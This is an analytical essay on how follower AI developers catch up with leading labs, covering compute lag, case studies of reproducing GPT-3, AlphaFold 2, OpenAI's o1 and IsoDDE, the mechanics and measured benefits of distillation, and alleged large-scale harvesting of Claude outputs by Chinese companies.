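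Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more, and that it might reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It expects followers to narrow the gap without closing it, but says the evidence is limited and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that conclusion. In the eight months since the essay was published, Moonshot has come within two or three months of the best public models on broad measures but has not passed them, which roughly matches Epoch AI's expectation.

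Suppose, as a rough calculation, that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Shared progress in techniques, at the rate Mertens and colleagues found, multiplies the effect of that compute by about another 3.5 a year. The leaders' effective compute then grows about 17-fold a year, or tenfold in roughly ten months, so a follower with a tenth of the compute and the same techniques would be about ten months behind. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind. Either the compute gap for those models is smaller than tenfold, or their developers get more from each chip than the leaders do, through distillation or methods of their own.

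The same arithmetic helps to explain why the lag has been steady. If followers' compute grows as fast as the leaders', the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the lag. Epoch AI tentatively favors this explanation, which implies that the lag would widen if American data centers grew faster than Chinese developers could obtain chips. American export controls make those chips harder to get. The leaders may also pull ahead by using more copies of better models to do their research, even if the compute ratio stays the same.

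None of this makes followers independent of the leaders. Epoch AI asks whether copying can close the gap, but the effect of a release depends on how wide the gap would have been without it. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and each year the leader finds methods that triple what its chips can do, while the follower finds none. If the follower copies every method promptly, it stays ten times behind in effective compute. If it can copy nothing, it is 30 times behind after one year and 90 times behind after two. So copying could help a follower a great deal without narrowing the gap, and it could be the main reason followers aren't further behind, even if they trail mainly because they have less compute.

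### Ideas and models that come from followers

Followers have contributed important methods of their own. Epoch AI names two from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains reasoning models by having them attempt each problem several times and reinforcing the attempts that score above the group's average.

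American companies have built on such work, and on the models themselves. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi in it, the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose Kimi after testing possible base models on coding knowledge and other skills. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large body of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

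Cursor's reinforcement learning method is a variant of GRPO, which came from DeepSeek. Cursor removed a step that biased the training toward answers of certain lengths, a flaw other researchers had already found. It also removed a step that exaggerated trivial differences between equally correct answers. Cursor therefore built on both DeepSeek's method and an improvement from at least one other group.

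Cursor's head of developer education, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. That quarter presumably leaves out the experiments Moonshot ran before it knew how to train the base, so it would understate the compute Moonshot contributed. Cursor's own work also mattered. Its reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts, which suggests that the model learned to solve new problems, not just to solve familiar ones more consistently. Composer 2.5, released in May, still used Kimi K2.5 as its base and rivaled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at programming for a fraction of the price, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

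Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers, used Kimi K3 in a similar way. It spent about two months training K3 in roughly 1,750 simulated legal work settings, and says that the resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many complex legal tasks as K3. Wu (2026) reports in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a round-up for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that the software companies Cognition, in the United States, and Cosine, in Britain, have also built their main models on Kimi. Open weights have made it practical for application developers to start training specialized models of their own. This spreads the skills of large-scale training to more companies, though it doesn't put a legal assistant on a path to AGI.

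Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, trained its Inkling model from scratch, but with a mixture-of-experts design that "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Such a model contains many specialized subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token, which saves compute. To begin the later stages of training, Thinking Machines used example answers written by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. It says this step took a small fraction of the compute and that most of the rest of this later training was large-scale reinforcement learning. In the company's published results, Inkling scored 77.6 percent on a standard set of programming problems, against 76.8 for K2.5, and 29.7 percent on a very hard general exam, against 29.4. The newer Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Inkling on both.

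*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes from launches like these that the borrowing goes both ways. However, some of what US developers borrow from Chinese models may have originated with the leading US companies. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of using covert methods to build K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. China's government calls such claims groundless. If the accusation is correct, Harvey's Tenet owes part of its ability to Anthropic's model, through K3.

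Moonshot also benefits from releasing its models' weights. Three days after it unveiled K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot's engineers can also read Cursor's published account of how it improved Kimi and use the same techniques in their next model.

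These exchanges show that followers learn from one another and that application developers learn from followers. They are weaker evidence that frontier labs also learn from others, which must be true if sharing speeds up the whole field. Cursor, Harvey and Thinking Machines all disclosed what they had borrowed, some more willingly than others, but none of them is a frontier lab. Frontier labs publish few details of how they train their best models. Epoch AI points out that they still follow the academic literature. They therefore probably pick up some of their followers' ideas, but this doesn't show how much faster they move as a result.

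## How quickly did others reproduce GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning model?

Researchers can often establish what outsiders knew at each date in the history of a single breakthrough. This can help them separate borrowed techniques from original ones, which they can't do with averages over hundreds of models. DeepMind trained a better language model than OpenAI's GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, although the first deliberate copy took 23 months. An academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about seven months. DeepSeek needed a little over four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. The leaders revealed much more in some cases than in others, so comparing the cases gives some idea of how much information a follower needs.

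### GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. It described the 175-billion-parameter model's design and main training settings. Four months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published the scaling laws behind it, which predict how language models improve with more parameters, text and compute. OpenAI withheld the model's weights and its software for spreading training over many chips. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service.

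Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities, covers the models that followed GPT-3 up to late 2022. Cottier is 90 percent confident that the first language model to outperform GPT-3 was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind finished training in December 2020. DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year, so the first publicly known rival was HyperClova, which the South Korean company Naver announced in May 2021.

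In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. The table gives Cottier's estimates for the two projects, each with a range in parentheses that Cottier is 90 percent confident contains the true figure.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
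| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Most of the saving probably came from newer chips. The Nvidia A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used, and they cost about the same to rent.

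Meta took 78 days, yet 23 months passed before anyone published a copy of GPT-3, which suggests that few developers wanted one. Cottier helps to explain this by distinguishing replication from incremental research. In a replication, a developer trains a new model from scratch with the same design as the original, and the new model scores within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. In incremental research, a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model. For example, Gopher was larger than GPT-3, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, divided text into tokens differently. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models from incremental research that appeared before OPT-175B. Their developers could probably have copied GPT-3 exactly, but a better or more novel model would attract more attention.

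Cottier knows of only one other group that tried to replicate GPT-3, the independent research collective EleutherAI, and it did not succeed. EleutherAI had free use of chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, but not enough of them. It ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model trained with less than a third of GPT-3's compute.

Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle for developers in general, followed by expertise in training very large models. On average, a project's compute cost about 16 times as much as its salaries (90 percent interval 3 to 81). This ratio probably understates how much expertise mattered, because a group may be unable to hire the right engineers at any salary it can afford. Money and skill can also partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3, because they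 would have had to train efficiently and succeed almost at the first attempt. With about $10 million, four people could have done it if they had two years' experience between them of training models with at least a billion parameters.

Other developers gradually published the details that OpenAI had left out, so methods were not a serious obstacle. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for training large models on many chips, and in 2021 its engineers helped write a paper on how to use thousands of chips at once. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all used Megatron-LM. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which tools, data sets, smaller models and scattered details spread first and make it easier to build the model that the leader is withholding.

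The Chinchilla paper of March 2022 further reduced the cost of matching GPT-3 by showing how to do it with less compute. OpenAI had trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier used a formula from the paper to find the model that would predict text equally well with the least compute. It would have 15 billion parameters and be trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. EleutherAI had already used nearly that much, 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, on its own model. A published method therefore made GPT-3's performance attainable for a group that had failed to replicate GPT-3 directly, provided that it could collect enough text.

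DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked an understanding of how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably language models improve with size. DeepMind had started to scale up its language models before OpenAI published GPT-3, but DeepMind researcher Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had paid less attention to scaling and took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

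The GPT-3 paper attracted little attention by itself. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype, and web searches for the model stayed low for about six weeks. Searches rose sharply in the second half of July 2020, after early users of the online service posted examples of GPT-3 writing software. Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the most important factor that sped up similar projects, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools, but is very unsure whether the July excitement changed plans at the largest labs.

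### How much time did the GPT-3 papers save?

The seven-month gap between GPT-3 and Gopher doesn't show how much OpenAI's publications sped up DeepMind, because DeepMind might have built a similar model anyway. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers, another six months would have passed before anyone else found the scaling laws or built a model with GPT-3's abilities (90 percent interval: 1 to 18 months).

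Cottier began with a related question, which was when experts in early 2020 would have expected a model like GPT-3. Three estimates went into the answer:

- The average growth in compute for earlier models pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper.
- The largest language models often used about ten times as much compute as the average trend. Allowing for that, the trend pointed to July 2020, a delay of 2 months.
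- A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about 12 months early.

Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier then lowered the figure to six months by judgment. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had said that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising, and the top labs had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. Cottier also widened the interval, knowing almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

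The final number depends heavily on these choices. Equal weights would have given 13 months instead of 11, and the adjustment from 11 to six does not follow a formula. The 25-month figure is itself an average of several trend lines, which put a GPT-3-sized model between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3. Cottier also uses the lack of any announcement of a similar model for a year as evidence, although DeepMind had Gopher for the last five months of that year without announcing it. Public announcements are therefore a poor guide to what labs could already do.

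The estimate is still useful because Cottier asked people who had worked on such models and showed every step. It supports the view that the papers saved other developers some months, but it is too imprecise to show whether they saved one month or a year and a half. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to publish.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years, research groups compete in CASP to predict the shapes of proteins whose structures are not yet public. In the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, which is roughly the percentage of the protein it predicted correctly. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets.

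DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 only in outline. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post from the week after the conference, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk had almost no detail. Two years earlier, DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold well enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away. AlQuraishi could report that training AlphaFold 2 had taken about 128 of Google's TPU chips for several weeks, but he had to guess at important steps, such as how the network turned a table of distances between amino acids into positions in space.

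A University of Washington team led by David Baker tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 without the details of its method. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five features of AlphaFold 2 they knew of from CASP14. It worked directly from the sequences of related proteins rather than from statistics about them. It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of its input. One part of the network handled the sequence and another a map of distances, and the two repeatedly exchanged information. Another network, designed to give consistent results however the protein is rotated, then refined the positions of the atoms. DeepMind trained all of these parts together, so errors in the final shape could be used to adjust every earlier step.

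Baek and colleagues tried many ways of combining these features. They first built a network with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distance map, which did considerably better than their CASP14 entry. They then added a third track for 3D positions and let all three exchange information throughout. As they understood it, AlphaFold 2 worked on positions only after it had finished processing sequences and distances, so their system, RoseTTAFold, was partly an original design.

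| Date | Information available to outsiders |
|---|---|
| End of 2020 | AlphaFold 2's CASP14 results and an outline of its method |
| May 15, 2021 | RoseTTAFold begins making predictions in CAMEO, a continuous blind test |
| June 2021 | Preprint describing RoseTTAFold |
| July 15, 2021 | AlphaFold 2's full method and code, and the final RoseTTAFold paper |

RoseTTAFold was making public predictions within six months of CASP14 and two months before Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses* reported that DeepMind had released its code, so its developers could not have copied DeepMind's paper. But they clearly drew on DeepMind's work. Baker told the journal Science that RoseTTAFold was "really based on their advances", according to GeekWire.

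UW Medicine's announcement, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, describes RoseTTAFold as having "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, which is somewhat generous. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent, according to Epoch AI's reading of a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper. RoseTTAFold probably took less compute to train. The Washington team used 64 V100 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half its estimate for AlphaFold 2.

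The ten-point gap does not measure how much the withheld details mattered. Baek and colleagues give several other possible reasons for it, including a shortage of chip memory, which limited the size of the networks they could try. DeepMind also used far more compute on each prediction. It reported using several chips for days on a single protein, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after finding related sequences.

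Much of what the team needed was already public before CASP14. Earlier papers had described networks that account for rotation, and AlQuraishi had published a system whose parts were all trained together. His group had spent two years on the kind of network that DeepMind used to refine atomic positions. Even so, he had not expected predictions this accurate until the end of the 2020s.

AlQuraishi argued that AlphaFold 2 had turned a scientific problem into an engineering problem. Experts know which pieces an engineering problem requires, even if assembling them takes years, whereas a scientific problem may take a year or a century because nobody knows whether a path to a solution exists. AlphaFold 2's results at CASP14 showed other teams that protein sequences contain enough information to predict shapes accurately. Until then, a team whose predictions were inaccurate couldn't tell whether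 its methods were poor or the information was missing from the sequences.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, and released a preview version the same day. It said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. It also published test scores and a few complete examples of the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought, partly because OpenAI wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

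DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online that November. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how it trained the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes R1 as the first fully open-source large reasoning model to match or exceed o1 on major benchmarks. Several other labs released reasoning models within months of o1.

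DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model whose only training was on a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, explains that the rewards came from simple rules. The model earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one or its code ran correctly, and if it put its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, GRPO, which Cursor later adapted.

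R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, as DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company therefore trained R1 itself in four stages, for which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the main quantities:

1. DeepSeek trained V3-Base to imitate a few thousand long, readable chains of thought. This is the "cold start".
2. It applied the same reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
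3. It had the resulting model solve many problems and kept only correct solutions, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, then trained V3-Base on the whole collection from the beginning.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again on a wider range of tasks, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek may have developed this method independently, followed o1's example, trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, or done some of each.

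DeepSeek's earlier work is good evidence that it developed part of R1 independently. It had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1, in a project on mathematics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the development of several research projects, traces R1 back to that work. DeepSeek says its earlier reinforcement learning had depended on examples that were slow to gather, so it tried doing without them. It also reported some approaches that failed, which suggests that it did not have OpenAI's recipe. However, the R1 paper doesn't date those failures, and a company explaining its reasons afterwards may leave out a rival's influence.

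The timing suggests that o1's example mattered too. DeepSeek had the algorithm for months before o1, yet it and several other companies released reasoning models only afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which a lab that sees a breakthrough realizes it can do the same and puts much more effort into trying. The name comes from the idea that more runners broke the four-minute barrier once one had done it. Epoch AI also reports a rumor that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If that is right, a well-equipped lab either needed little more than the announcement or had already nearly built a reasoning model itself.

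The evidence that R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs is weaker. OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply train on them, and R1-Zero shows that V3-Base could learn to reason from rewards alone. But V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI models' answers in its training text, and the origin of R1's cold-start examples is partly unknown. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, found that these examples came from several sources, including R1-Zero answers corrected by people, and that DeepSeek had not disclosed the exact mixture.

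Some outside analysts try to guess which models learned from which by comparing the words they overuse. Epoch AI notes that this method could suggest DeepSeek once trained on OpenAI's outputs and later switched to Google's, but isn't sure how much weight to give it. Training on another company's outputs could have improved R1's style or saved time on the cold start, but it can't easily explain R1-Zero's gains from trial and error.

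### What R1 cost compared with o1

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For o1 it offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. OpenAI has never confirmed the inputs to the o1 estimate. Epoch AI assumed that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute, and either assumption could be wrong.

Even if both figures are right, they are a poor measure of the compute needed to copy the new technique. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its basic training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly four-fifths of Epoch AI's total for R1. The o1 estimate assumes that basic training accounts for nearly all of the compute. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly between the compute used to train two ordinary language models,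 one of which DeepSeek had trained before it released R1. A developer without a model like V3 would have had to train one before it could use the method.

DeepSeek's publication spread the technology further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls R1's training process the de facto reference for building reasoning models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had shown that such models could work, and DeepSeek's release gave other developers a method, open weights and smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

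### A case from 2026: IsoDDE

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery company, revealed even less about IsoDDE, a system that predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs and antibodies. Its 27-page report was full of test results but gave little indication of how to achieve them, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic did not release the weights or the code. It did not offer outsiders online access either, as *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* pointed out at the time, so they could neither check the results nor train on the system's outputs.

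Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, nevertheless said he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. In July 2026 the research group Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, with weights and training code, and claimed it was as accurate as IsoDDE in predicting structures (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026)). If the claim holds, an open project caught up in five months with only IsoDDE's published scores as a target.

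The details do not fully support that claim. The same paper compares several systems on antibodies and reports that OpenDDE narrows but does not close the gap to IsoDDE. OpenDDE also predicts only structures so far, while IsoDDE can estimate how strongly a drug will bind to its target. Tamarind Bio, which sells access to such models, tested OpenDDE separately in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*. OpenDDE got 76.1 percent of antibody predictions right on one benchmark, against a published 47.9 percent for AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system. On a harder set designed to exclude recent structures from training, its lead shrank to 64.5 percent against 60.9. Tamarind could not include IsoDDE in the comparison.

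OpenDDE probably draws more on AlphaFold 3 than on IsoDDE. Its main change to AlphaFold 3's design was to triple the width of one central part of the network, which made that part take about nine times as much compute to run. Aureka did most of the training on 400 chips. Jaderberg called IsoDDE's models "profoundly different" from other efforts. If that is right, Aureka came near IsoDDE's results by putting more compute into a published design, without finding Isomorphic's method.

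IsoDDE's example may not even have determined the timing. Two other open models, ESMFold2 and Protenix-v2, appeared within weeks of OpenDDE, and Tamarind found that both beat AlphaFold 3 on the easier benchmark. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop an earlier open model, told Scientific American in February that his team was already seeing gains from public data. He also called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match", so the report at least gave competitors a target.

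### What followers could do without a recipe

| Breakthrough | Public method at the start | Follower | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Design and main settings | Gopher, a better model | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | Design and main settings, later also training tools | OPT-175B, a replication | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Outline of five features | RoseTTAFold, less accurate | About 7 months |
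| o1 | General approach | DeepSeek-R1, similar on major tests | 4 months |
| IsoDDE | Almost nothing | OpenDDE, similar in part | 5 months |

Followers were no slower when the leader disclosed less, but secrecy may still have an effect, because the followers also started with different resources. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm when OpenAI announced o1, while most developers in 2020 had nothing close to the compute for GPT-3. The times are also counted from the leader's announcement rather than from when it finished the work. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would mean DeepMind needed 14 months to reproduce it.

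A demonstration can change a follower's decision even if it reveals no technical information. Suppose a lab could try a new training method for $10 million, and success would be worth $30 million. If the lab gives the method a 20 percent chance of working, the expected return is $6 million, which is less than the attempt would cost. After a rival shows that the method works, the lab may raise its estimate of its own chances to 80 percent. The expected return is then $24 million, so the attempt is worth making. The lab also has a reason to continue after its first attempts fail, since it knows that a solution exists.

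This fits the best-equipped followers. DeepMind and Google could already afford to build a GPT-3 and mainly needed to believe it was worth building. The Washington team had years of experience with protein structures, and DeepSeek had its reinforcement learning method, GRPO. But they all also knew something about how the original systems worked. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's design, DeepMind's talk named the features that mattered, and OpenAI revealed that o1's gains came from reinforcement learning. Even a one-line description like OpenAI's can spare a follower many experiments by ruling out most of the alternatives.

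Detailed recipes mattered more to developers with less money or experience. EleutherAI relied on Nvidia's training software, and the Chinchilla paper made it feasible for the group to match GPT-3. Recipes may also help developers close the last part of a gap. After DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in a journal, several groups built their own versions, and MIT Jameel Clinic reported that one, Boltz-1, was as accurate as the original. RoseTTAFold, built from an outline, had fallen about ten points short of AlphaFold 2. Reproducing a model can still be hard when its method is published. A large consortium led by AlQuraishi had to take AlphaFold 3's code apart piece by piece to build OpenFold3, a version available for commercial use, and launched it only in October 2025 (Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*).

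Published methods and demonstrations did not remove the need for compute. EleutherAI knew how OpenAI had designed GPT-3 and had seen that it worked, but lacked the compute to train a copy. R1's published method is likewise most useful to a developer that has a strong base model or can download one.

These cases probably make copying look easier than it usually is. They are famous because others followed quickly, and a technique that a lab has kept secret would not appear here. OpenAI, DeepMind and Isomorphic also announced their results, so nobody can tell from these cases how long followers would have taken if they had not known there was anything to reproduce.

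## How much does a follower gain from a leading lab's model outputs or weights?

A follower can train on a leading model's outputs or start from its weights without knowing how the leader made it. Training on outputs may let a follower reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. Nobody has published a measurement of this reduction for a recent Chinese model, and most of those who have offered an opinion have a stake in the answer.

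### How distillation works

Suppose a follower wants its model to get better at fixing bugs in software. It could distill a stronger model, the "teacher", in four steps:

1. It collects prompts, such as several hundred thousand bug reports and the code they refer to.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It filters the answers, for example by running each repaired program and keeping those that pass their tests.
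4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, just as the model earlier learned to predict ordinary text.

Developers call the last step supervised fine-tuning. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, says the data sets for this step usually contain around a million prompts. He writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the prompts are often harder to get than the answers.

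Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. If s is the student's probability for each word, training tries to minimize

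loss = −[0.90 × ln s(Canberra) + 0.08 × ln s(Sydney) + 0.02 × ln s(Melbourne)]

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that sees only the written answer "Canberra" minimizes −ln s(Canberra) instead, so it doesn't learn that the teacher gave Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for the older method to work, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so their customers have to train students on the text alone.

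Distillation also can't replace the reinforcement learning that reasoning models need, because that training requires a model to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the follower has to supply it.

A teacher can still make reinforcement learning easier to start. Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the model will have at least one success to learn from on only 1.6 percent of the problems (1 − 0.999¹⁶). If training on a teacher's answers beforehand raises the chance per try to 5 percent, that share rises to 56 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

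Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers this head start useful but not necessary. A developer can instead have its own model answer each problem many times and train on the correct answers, though this takes more compute. It can also skip worked examples altogether, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Beren thinks the hard parts are designing varied training tasks that a model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs.

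### What experiments have found

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment, using its own R1 as the teacher and several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, as students. Epoch AI compiled the scores below. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
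|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1 on MATH but fell more than 20 points short on the other two tests. The smallest student's GPQA score was only about nine points better than guessing. Epoch AI estimates that R1's outputs reduced the basic training compute the students needed to reach their MATH scores by a factor of hundreds or more, but only several-fold for their GPQA scores. A developer that looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability its student had gained.

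DeepSeek's R1 paper also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, and distillation helped a fairly small model much more. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's answers, the model scored 47 percent on AIME and 55 percent on GPQA. The same model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent.

These results show how well distillation can work, but not how much Chinese developers have gained from American ones, because R1 is itself a follower's model. The conditions were also unusually favorable. The student models started out much weaker than R1 and could learn from its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers. A company such as Moonshot, whose models are close to the frontier, has less to learn from a teacher.

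There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, a fully open model released in November 2025, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which took about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation saved, since Olmo 3's developers made other improvements too. The figure also leaves out the compute used for the teacher models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Olmo team used millions of hours of chip time to generate synthetic data, which is model-written text used for training.

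OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI distilled from larger ones, are another hint. They probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, which is hard to fit into a small model.

Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving on these few cases and calls the evidence "patchy". If the leaders' effective compute grows 17-fold a year, a threefold saving is equivalent to ln 3 / ln 17, or 0.39 years of growth, which is between four and five months. A sixfold saving is equivalent to between seven and eight months. The best open-weight models lag by about three to eight months, so on these figures distillation could close roughly half of the gap that would otherwise exist. That estimate is probably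 too high for the strongest followers, which use distillation mainly in one stage of training.

### What the American labs allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of violating its terms and its restrictions on use from China by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, a Washington think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, also reports Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba.

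| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP cautions that these allegations come from the provider itself, cover different periods and have not been independently verified. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity.

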